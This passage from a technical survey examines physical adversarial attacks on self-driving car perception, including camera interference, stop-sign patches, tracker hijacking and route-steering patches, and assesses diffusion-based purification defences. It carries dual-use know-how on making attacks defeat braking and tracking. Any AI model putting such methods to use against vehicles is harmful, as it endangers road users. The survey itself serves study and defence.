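Some attacks interfere with the recording and leave the objects in the scene untouched. Sound can disrupt image stabilisation that relies on small motion sensors. At a suitable frequency, it causes false readings, and the camera blurs an otherwise steady image by correcting for shaking that did not occur. Electromagnetic signals can induce voltages in a camera's electronics and corrupt the image data. Both attacks require equipment near the vehicle but no access to its software. A digital test with simulated blur or corrupted lines can measure how the network's output changes, but it cannot establish whether the sound or electromagnetic signal would reach a camera inside a moving car.

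Optical changes at the lens are simpler. *Adversarial camera stickers* proposed placing a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera itself. The sticker affects every object the camera records, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each sign separately but does need access to the victim's car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studied passive optical attacks on the camera that target depth estimation. Deliberate scratches could be hard to tell from ordinary wear.

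An attacker can project light onto an object without touching it or the car. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected patterns onto a target and made parts of objects disappear from the estimated depth. They tried each candidate pattern in the real scene and measured the result, rather than simulating the projector, surface and camera as an attack using EOT would.

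Their search used an evolution strategy, which draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that worked best. It needs only the depth network's output, not its gradients. The measurements include the quirks of the projector and camera, which a simulation might miss. But every candidate requires a real projection and a real camera image, and a pattern tuned to one scene may not carry over to another.

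## Whether a fooled detector changes what the car does

Most of the success rates so far measure the output of a single network. A car also has a tracker and a planner between that output and its brakes, often with radar or lidar, and sometimes a map or a memory of recent signs. A detector can therefore miss a stop sign in most frames without changing how the car drives. Some researchers conclude that laboratory attacks overstate the danger, while others argue that attacks designed for the whole system are still dangerous. Much of the evidence for both views comes from the same group at the University of California, Irvine.

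### How a track survives missed frames

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe how a tracker adds an object after $H$ consecutive detections and deletes it after $R$ consecutive misses. For a camera with 30 frames a second, they cite recommended values of $H=6$ and $R=60$, so the tracker takes a fifth of a second to add an object and two seconds to delete one. While an object goes undetected, the tracker predicts its position from its last known position and speed. One matching detection resets the count of misses.

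Suppose a tracker deletes a pedestrian after 10 consecutive misses, and an attack hides the pedestrian in each frame with a fixed probability, independently of the other frames. The chance that a given stretch of 10 frames contains only misses is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$$

for hiding rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The attacker gets more than one try, however. In one second of video at 30 frames a second, the chance of at least one run of 10 misses is about 87% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower.

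A patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, because the patch stays in view and its size, angle and lighting barely change. Misses therefore come in runs, which makes a deleted track more likely than the formula predicts, since the formula treats misses as independent. But a run may do no harm, for instance if it happens while the car is still far away and has plenty of time to detect the pedestrian again.

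Jia and colleagues calculated that an attack needs a success rate of over 98% to erase an object when $R=60$, because 59 missed detections in 60 frames are not enough. That requirement applies to those 60 frames, not to the car's whole approach. An attack that failed for 100 frames and then worked for the next 60 would delete the track with an average success rate of only 38%.

### Other sensors, emergency braking and the driver

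Radar or lidar can detect a car or pedestrian that the camera's detector has missed, though neither helps much with reading signs. The benefit depends on which parts of the car use the extra sensor. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenPilot with emergency braking switched off, dependent on the attacked camera network, or equipped with an independent sensor. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the model's outputs steer the vehicle and so affect the camera's next images.

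Their emergency system divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It starts to brake when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's own speed, in metres per second, divided by 3.8. A car travelling at 50 mph behind one travelling at 30 mph would start braking 5.9 seconds from collision, when the gap is about 53 metres. If the system relies on the attacked network and the network overestimates the distance by 15 metres, the car doesn't start braking until the gap is about 38 metres.

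Chen and colleagues found that an independent sensor was critical for emergency braking. Simple safety mechanisms and driver intervention could prevent more accidents than some machine-learning defences. Attacks on steering were harder to stop, although very alert drivers did much better than average ones. The simulated driver normally took 2.5 seconds to react, and a car at 50 mph covers 56 metres in that time. The test did not measure how often a printed patch would work, because the team inserted the wrong distances and steering values directly at the network's output.

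### Stop signs in a complete driving pipeline

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs make a car run the sign. They printed full-size attacked signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then randomly dropped stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a standard controller.

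The tests covered RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, on four detectors at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with 10 runs for each setting. At speeds where the car stopped correctly for a clean sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line. On the detectors alone, the same attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71%.

Those averages exaggerate what the attacks achieved. RP2's 71% was measured on YOLOv2, which did not detect even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. By the same measure, an unaltered sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66%. The table shows the same problem for FTE on the newer YOLOv5. It lists the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, and the last column is for SysAdv, a redesigned version of the attack.

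| Distance to sign | Clean sign | Original FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the simulated car needed about 20 metres to stop. The original attack was effective at distances over 30 metres, but the detector found the sign in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, which was early enough to brake. SysAdv shifted the misses to the distances that matter for braking, and the car failed to stop at the sign in all 10 runs.

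Wang and colleagues made two changes to achieve this. The first concerns the sizes at which the attacker optimises the patch. Earlier attacks gave every size in the chosen range equal weight, but a car approaching at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small. If $s$ is the sign's size in the image, $L$ its real size, $f$ the focal length, $v$ the car's speed and $\eta$ the frame rate, the number of frames $F$ per unit of image size is

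$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}.$$

Halving the size therefore quadruples the number of frames, and SysAdv weights the sizes accordingly. The second change excludes distances at which the car is too close to stop or the detector can't find a clean sign.

Across six combinations of attack, detector and speed, violations rose from zero to about 70% on average, but the increase varied widely. With YOLOv5 at 25 mph, where the car can stop in about 10 metres, the standard SysAdv patch caused no violations, and a version with an extra smoothness term caused one violation in 10 runs. The attack is harder at lower speeds because the patch has to keep working at closer range.

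The original attacks' score of zero also depends on the car's settings. In a further test of FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the team used tracker settings from Apollo, which deletes an object after 6 missed frames, and Autoware, another open driving system, which deletes it after 5. With gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's. With firmer braking of 6 metres per second squared, it caused none. Gentle braking has to begin about 36 metres from the stop line, where the original attack hides the sign almost completely. YOLOv5 also misses most clean signs at that distance, so the patch may not be the only cause of the violations.

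Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. A previously published adversarial T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. Wang and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system therefore holds for their main stop-sign tests, but not for all the attacks they tested. Their simulator treats frames within the same five-metre range as independent, which probably makes long sequences of missed detections rarer than they would be in real driving.

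### Published attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The manufacturers' networks were secret, so the team computed the attack patches on YOLOv5 and the older Faster R-CNN, then tested whether they also fooled the cars.

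Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute network, car and sign. The team ran each combination three times. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks in the original papers.

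One possible reason is that cars remember signs. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while a creating attack needs to succeed only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ in the $j$-th of $m$ periods long enough for the car to memorise a sign, its chances over the whole approach are

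$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

With five periods and a success rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a creating attack 97%. When the team applied this measure to white-box attacks on research detectors, RP2's success rate fell from 57% to 7% and SIB's from 87% to 45%. The formulas again assume independence, so they probably underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often creating attacks do when the same patch stays in view. Even so, a defence may only have to restore the sign briefly to stop a hiding attack, whereas it has to work in every period to stop a creating attack.

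Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because the car without a memory for signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that was fooled had one. Many patches probably did not transfer to the unknown networks. Maps can't have helped the cars, since the team put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a car park. The team also surveyed 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the function used anything except the camera.

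The test cars drove at 5 mph for safety, so they took 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. This favoured the cars, because the detector had far more time to detect the sign at least once. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous, because it includes every car sold by five brands, whereas the team tested one model from each of four.

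The results are still good evidence that a patch computed on a public neural network is unlikely to work on an unknown production car. They are much less reassuring about an attacker who has obtained the car's own network and can tune the patch to it.

### Attacks aimed at the tracker or the whole car

An attacker who knows how the tracker works can fool it without hiding an object for two seconds. Jia and colleagues developed tracker hijacking, which removes the correct box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The false box has to overlap the predicted position enough for the tracker to accept it as the same object. The tracker then calculates a false sideways speed and keeps moving the predicted position in that direction after the attack stops. The detector finds the real object again, but the object may now be too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match the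 two. A parked car can then appear to pull out into the road, or the car ahead can appear to move out of the way.

On 20 short videos, the attack needed two to three frames on average and almost always worked with three. An attack that only removed boxes worked at most 25% of the time before it reached the tracker's deletion limit. The tests were digital, used clips the team had picked as suitable, and did not include a planner or brakes. With the recommended settings, a real car ahead would be missing from the tracker for 0.2 seconds, which may be too short to cause a crash. A false track of a parked car pulling out could last two seconds, so unnecessary braking is the more plausible danger.

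Some newer attacks try to control the target car's route. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, in which an attacker drives ahead of the target and displays patches prepared in advance. The attacker chooses each patch based on where they want the target to go next, and uses GPS to help keep the vehicle in position. The attack worked in a simulator and on a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle, but these tests do not establish that it would work on a production car.

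Results are also mixed for planners that go directly from sensor data to a path. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners on one recorded drive, but across all the recordings, one planner's driving score dropped by at most 3.3%. Success rates can be misleading for whole planners too, since random patches had "success rates" of 45% and 55% in two comparisons even though the average driving score barely changed.

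*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware partly because detector errors don't always cause driving errors. It also cites earlier work in which patches on the road made a car leave its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring constantly adjusts the steering, so such an attack doesn't have to erase a remembered object first.

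### Disturbed cameras in closed-loop driving

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested camera attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving systems that combine camera and lidar data in one network. They ran the tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They left the lidar data intact and applied simulated acoustic blur, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or faint changes that make detectors report ghost objects to the camera images. The attacker had no access to either driving system.

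The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives the score when the attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second). Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
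|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acoustic blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, budget 4 | 23 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, budget 8 | 5.4 | 22 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Interference, low | 13 | 13 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

Both systems drove very badly under constant blur, which accounts for much of the paper's headline drop of up to 99%. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. It failed even though its lidar data was clean, so a second sensor does not guarantee safety when the network has learned to rely on both.

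The other results are much less regular. Severe interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost at once, but the same interference in every fourth frame left its score at 100. In three of the nine interference settings, Interfuser did better than it had without an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes cover something important. Chance probably matters too, because all the scores come from one 1,130-metre route, with a single score for each setting, and running one red light can lower a perfect score to 70. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, but that controller also made the car drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack.

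The team's attack detector, also called AD², looks for inconsistencies between cameras and over time. It takes images from the left, centre and right cameras at two consecutive moments, and a small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. An attention module, which weighs each view directly against the others, compares the three overlapping views, and a second module does the same for the two moments. A final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks.

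AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, although they came from a different route than the training samples. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. CyberDet, an existing detector, reached 98.1% accuracy and took 0.26 milliseconds. However, the training and test images contained the same three simulated attacks, so AD²'s perfect score may partly reflect traces that the simulations leave in the images. An anomaly detection method that learned only from clean images could detect the blur, but not the ghost objects or the interference.

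Sahu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for the sound and electromagnetic attacks, but not for the ghost objects, which are digital changes. They also did not connect the detector to the driving systems, so it is unknown whether an alarm would come early enough for the car to stop safely.

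## Diffusion purification: adding noise and removing it

A detector such as AD² can warn that a camera image is unreliable, but the car still needs a usable image of the road. Purification is meant to repair the image. Most later diffusion-based purification methods build on DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested on image classifiers in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Earlier purifiers used other kinds of generative model and usually did worse than adversarial training, particularly against attackers who knew about the purifier.

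### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure takes an image, which may or may not contain an attack, with its values scaled to run from −1 to 1. It first adds noise with the DDPM formula, but with time running continuously from 0 to 1 instead of in 1,000 steps. In place of $a_t$, the formula then contains

$$\alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}.$$

The noise level $t^*$ is where the noising stops, so $t^*=0.15$ corresponds to step 150. The function $\beta$ sets how quickly noise is added.

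DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps of size $h$:

$$x_{t-h}=x_t+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x_t+2s_\theta(x_t,t)\big]+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z'.$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score. Each step makes the image a little more probable, reverses some of the fading, and adds a little new noise $z'$. With $h=0.001$, purification from $t^*=0.15$ takes 150 passes through the network. The purified image then goes to the classifier.

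Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining. Nie and colleagues used publicly available diffusion models and ordinary classifiers, so the same purifier can protect several classifiers against attacks that nobody planned for. With adversarial training, the developer has to choose in advance which attacks to train on.

The diffusion model has learned to separate natural images from Gaussian noise. An adversarial pattern is neither, but if it is faint and irregular, the model will probably remove most of it along with the added noise. The model is less likely to remove a pattern that looks like part of a street.

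### What the theory proves

Nie and colleagues support this intuition with a theorem about whole collections of images. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to level $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. For DiffPure's noising process,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t\|q_t)\le 0 .$$

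The Fisher divergence $D_F$ is the average squared difference between the scores of the clean and attacked distributions. It cannot be negative, so adding noise always brings the two distributions closer together.

However, this is true of almost any two collections of images, including street scenes with a pedestrian and the same scenes without one. The theorem gives no reason to expect the attack to disappear before the pedestrian does. That happens only if the attack changes the image less than the pedestrian does, or is less likely under the diffusion model.

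A second theorem concerns the damage to the image. With high probability, the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the original clean image $x$ satisfies

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\, C_s,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, $C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixels and the chosen probability, and $C_s$ reflects the largest score the network can output. At $t^*=0$ only the first term remains, and purification leaves the attack intact. The other two terms grow with $t^*$.

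The bound is very loose. With the usual noise schedule, the second term alone allows a typical error of 0.73 per pixel value at $t^*=0.15$, more than a third of the full range. Images with errors that large would be of little use to a classifier, and DiffPure's actual output is much closer to the original. The theorem correctly describes the trade-off, but a developer can't use it to choose the noise level.

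### How much of an attack the noise hides

The numbers here are a separate calculation, not results from Nie and colleagues. They describe their schedule as linear. With DDPM's usual end values, which Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, also used, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20 in continuous time, and at $t^*=0.15$

$$\alpha=e^{-(0.1\times0.15\;+\;9.95\times0.15^2)}\approx0.79 .$$

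Noising multiplies the image by 0.89 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. A perturbation of 4/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 becomes 8/255, or 0.031, on the scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide. The multiplication by 0.89 then reduces it to 0.028, so the noise's standard deviation is about 17 times as large as the perturbation in any single pixel.

But the attack is spread over many pixels, and its small changes add up, as they do in FGSM. Suppose someone who knows the attacker's pattern multiplies each pixel value by +1 or −1 to match the sign of the pattern at that point, then adds up the results. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, the ratio of signal to noise in this sum is

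$$\frac{0.028\times150{,}528}{0.46\times\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 23 .$$

So noising hides the perturbation from view but does not erase it. In terms of the first theorem, the KL divergence between the noised versions of a single image and its attacked copy is half the square of this ratio. That is about 275, still far from zero.

The table shows how these quantities change with the noise level. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the 4/255 perturbation over the whole image.

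| $t^*$ | Weight of image | Standard deviation of noise | 4/255 perturbation, per pixel | Full-range patch pixel | Whole-image ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.031 | 2.0 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.030 | 1.9 | 36 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.028 | 1.8 | 23 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.020 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.009 | 0.6 | 4 |

An attack can fail even when the ratio is high, because the denoising network has no copy of the attacker's pattern and may well discard it. But the noisy image still contains information about the pattern, and an attacker who knows the purifier can search for a pattern that the network keeps.

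Adversarial patches are harder to hide with noise. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 2 on this scale. At $t^*=0.15$, the change in that single pixel is still 1.8, nearly four times the standard deviation of the noise. The noisy image given to the diffusion model therefore shows the patch as clearly as any other high-contrast object. A noise level high enough to hide the patch would destroy much of the scene, so other defences locate the patch and repaint only that area.

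### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues chose $t^*$ by experiment. As $t^*$ rose, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, increasing $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised it on attacked images from 77.4% to 81.4%. The attack used an approximate gradient for the purifier.

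The best noise level depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 0.075 to 0.15. The highest value was for StAdv, an attack that slightly shifts parts of an image instead of changing their brightness. For portraits with an attack budget of 16/255, Nie and colleagues used 0.4 and 0.5.

The best amount of noise also depends on the strength of the attack used to test the defence. When Lee and Kim used a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy kept rising until about $t^*=0.2$. A developer who tunes a purifier against a weak attack is therefore likely to add too little noise. Lee and Kim also point out that the diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples, so its training offers no proper way to validate these settings. Nobody knows in advance how strong an attack on a car will be.

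Purification can lower accuracy on clean images, meaning those that nobody has attacked. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. DiffPure at $t^*=0.15$ reduced clean accuracy by an average of 8.62% for the convolutional network ResNet-50. The reductions for two transformer-based networks, ViT and Swin-B, were 5.60% and 6.79%. Amerehi and Healy note that earlier studies usually leave this figure out. It matters a great deal for driving, because the purifier would have to process every frame and nearly all frames would be clean.

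### The original results

In 2022, DiffPure outperformed the best adversarially trained classifiers on the main benchmarks. The attacker used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes Auto-PGD, and computed gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. The last column of the table gives the highest robust accuracy among the compared adversarially trained models that used no extra training data.

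| Images and budget | Classifier | $t^*$ | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.10 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.15 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 0.15 | 73.6% | 43.2% | 35.5% |

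These figures are now mainly of historical interest because Lee and Kim later reduced the CIFAR-10 result to 46.8% with a better way of computing the attack.

Even in the original tests, DiffPure's accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker knew. When the attacker computed image changes against the ResNet-50 classifier alone, the classifier with DiffPure labelled 67.0% of ImageNet images correctly, almost as many as without an attack. When the attacker also took the purifier into account, accuracy fell to 40.9%.

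DiffPure's clearest advantage was its performance against different kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel scored 49.0% against those attacks, but only 19.2% against attacks that limit the total size of the change, and 4.8% against StAdv. An ordinary ResNet-50 with DiffPure at $t^*=0.125$ scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% respectively. These scores may be lower against stronger attacks, but the purifier's independence from any one attack is an advantage in automated driving.

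Nie and colleagues named speed as one of two main limitations. Purifying one ImageNet image at $t^*=0.15$ and classifying it took 17.1 seconds on a V100 graphics card, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. They considered this too slow for real-time use, and faster purifiers have since become a separate research topic.

The second, Nie and colleagues wrote, was that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours, so DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. One possible reason, based on the noise calculation, is that independent noise averages out over a large area and so does not hide a tint. If one colour channel shifts by 4/255 across a 224 by 224 pixel image, the shift in that channel's average at $t^*=0.15$ is still more than 13 times as large as the noise in the average. The denoiser is also unlikely to remove a tint, since natural photographs vary in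 colour. This could be a problem with coloured light from a projector, or with any change that makes a traffic light or sign harder to identify by its colour.

### Guidance and repeated purification

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) introduces GDMP (guided diffusion model for purification), which keeps the purified image close to the input to preserve more of the scene. An attacked image differs only slightly from the clean one, so an output close to the attacked image should also be close to the clean one. (This is not one of the Wang teams that tested attacks on traffic signs.)

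GDMP noises the attacked image to the level $t$ that the backward run has reached, and compares it with the current image $x_t$. It then shifts the mean of the next denoising step in the direction that reduces the difference:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu-s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t,x_t^{\text{adv}}),\;\Sigma\big).$$

$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance of the ordinary denoising step. The distance $D$ is either the mean squared error or the negative of SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The strength of the guidance varies over the run:

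$$s_t=c\,\frac{3\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{a_t}} .$$

The numerator is roughly the largest noise value in a pixel, and the denominator is the largest remaining perturbation. The constant $c$ is set by experiment. Guidance is strong early in the backward run, when noise hides the attack in the comparison image, and weakens as the attack becomes visible again.

GDMP also replaces one long purification with several short ones. On CIFAR-10 it used four rounds, each adding noise for 36 steps and then removing it. This takes 144 denoising steps in total, but the noise in each round never exceeds a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.45 in a single run of 144 steps. A later round can remove what an earlier one left behind, but with too many rounds the image gradually drifts from the original.

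Against an attacker who knew only the classifier, GDMP without guidance had a robust accuracy of 88.7%, and guidance raised this to 90.1%. Lee and Kim then attacked the classifier and purifier together, and the benefit disappeared:

| GDMP on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean images | Attack through the purifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| No guidance | 87.7% | 38.4% |
| Guidance by mean squared error | 90.0% | 24.1% |
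| Guidance by SSIM | 93.8% | 6.9% |

Guidance preserved more of the original image, as the clean accuracy shows. But the attacked image is the purifier's only reference, so guidance also preserves more of the attack. For a car that must handle capable attackers, the small gain against uninformed ones isn't worth this loss.

Lee and Kim kept the repeated rounds but removed the guidance. On CIFAR-10, their purifier uses four rounds of 30 denoising steps, two of 50 and two of 125, and combines the results of ten such runs. It was more robust than DiffPure in their tests, but it needs 4,700 steps per image.

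Researchers have recently questioned whether every image, or every part of an image, should receive the same amount of noise. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adapts the noise to each image, and *Divide and Conquer* (2025) combines different kinds of noise treatment. Varying the noise seems sensible for driving, where a frame can contain both a large truck and a distant child.

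### Schedules, solvers and randomness

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, studied three further choices that DiffPure had largely taken over from image generation. The first is the noising formula. DiffPure fades the image as it adds noise, but a "variance-exploding" process leaves the image at full strength:

$$x_t=x+\sigma(t)\,z .$$

Zhang and colleagues argue that different images stay distinguishable for longer this way. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust accuracy was similar at almost every noise level, whereas the fading process worked well only in a narrow range.

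The difference must come from how fast the schedule adds noise and how well each network removes it, because fading alone can't explain it. Dividing DiffPure's noisy image at $t^*=0.15$ by the original image's weight of 0.89 gives a variance-exploding image with $\sigma=0.52$, which contains exactly the same information. Adding noise more slowly does have the practical benefit of making the noise level easier to set.

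The second choice is the numerical method for the backward run. Zhang and colleagues compared the simple Euler–Maruyama method, which DiffPure uses, with Heun's method, which corrects each step with a second evaluation. With only 25 steps, Heun's method generated far better pictures from pure noise, scoring 3.7 on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, against 22.4 for Euler–Maruyama. For purification, the two were practically equal, with robust accuracies of 88.07% and 88.04%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because purification starts from a slightly noisy photograph, which leaves less room for numerical errors to build up.

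This means the best image generator is not necessarily the best purifier, and a purifier may need far fewer steps. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues cut network evaluations from 120 to 16, and robust accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.1%. However, the attacker in that test knew only the classifier. When Lee and Kim attacked the purifier as well, more denoising steps generally made the defence more robust.

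The third choice is how much fresh noise to add during the backward run. Zhang and colleagues control this with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$dx=\Big[f(x,t)-\tfrac12(1+\lambda^2)\,g^2(t)\,s_\theta(x,t)\Big]dt+\lambda\,g(t)\,d\bar w .$$

$f$ and $g$ describe the noising process, and $d\bar w$ is the fresh noise. The backward run is deterministic at $\lambda=0$ and fully random at $\lambda=1$, as in DiffPure. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 90.5% at $\lambda=0$, 93.4% at the best setting of $\lambda=0.75$, and 93.0% at $\lambda=1$. Some randomness helps, but the exact amount makes little difference.

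In the original DiffPure tests, the defence scored 70.6% with a random backward run and 39.9% with a deterministic one. The gap was much smaller under Lee and Kim's stronger attack. The random DDPM sampler did about 8 percentage points better than deterministic DDIM at step 100, but the two were about equal at step 200. Part of the apparent benefit of randomness in 2022 probably came from making the attacker's gradients less useful.

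Purify++ reached a robust accuracy of 83.3% on CIFAR-10 against the approximate-gradient attack, compared with 81.4% for DiffPure. The difference is about ten of the 512 images tested, which isn't strong evidence that the new design is safer.

### From one label to many boxes

In the classification tests, a purifier succeeds if the classifier still ranks the correct label first. The object usually fills much of the picture, so losing some texture or a sharp edge may not matter. A detector, however, has to find every relevant object. If purification slightly lowers its confidence in a distant pedestrian, the score can fall below the detection threshold, and the detector then misses the pedestrian just as it would under a hiding attack.

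A pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall might differ in brightness from the background by 10% of the range. At $t^*=0.15$, the pedestrian's signal-to-noise ratio is about 8, while that of the 4/255 perturbation, calculated in the same way over the whole image, is 23. Changing $t^*$ scales both ratios by the same factor, so noise alone can't hide the attack and leave the pedestrian visible.

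The comparison looks better for the pedestrian if the detector uses only the area inside the box, where the perturbation has a ratio of just 1.3. Real detectors also use the surroundings, so the true comparison lies somewhere between the two. The result then depends heavily on whether the diffusion model recognises a small, faint shape as a person rather than as grain on the road. A model trained mostly on photographs of large, centred objects may be poorly prepared for that. It could also make the opposite error and turn an ambiguous dark spot into something that looks like an obstacle.

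The position of box edges also matters. mAP@0.5 allows a sideways error of a third of the box's width, which is less than 3 pixels for this pedestrian. For a car 200 pixels wide, a 3-pixel error would not affect the score. Distance estimates can be even more sensitive. With a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 40 metres away touches the road 35 pixels below the horizon in the image. If purification moves that point up by 2 pixels, the object appears to be 42.4 metres away. At 10 metres, the same shift adds only 14 centimetres.

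The purifier draws new noise for each frame, so some of these errors will change from frame to frame, and a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. A tracker does not help when an object is so small or faint that the diffusion model removes it almost every time. It can also register changing errors in a box's position as movement.

Diffusion purification is harder at high resolution. The ImageNet diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and Wang and colleagues had to enlarge their 224-pixel images before purification and shrink them afterwards. A camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 32 times as many pixels as the model's input. Shrinking the frame to a width of 256 pixels would reduce a pedestrian's height from 40 pixels to about 5. Cutting the frame into tiles would preserve the detail, but it would take 40 tiles, and objects that cross a boundary could come out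 differently on each side.

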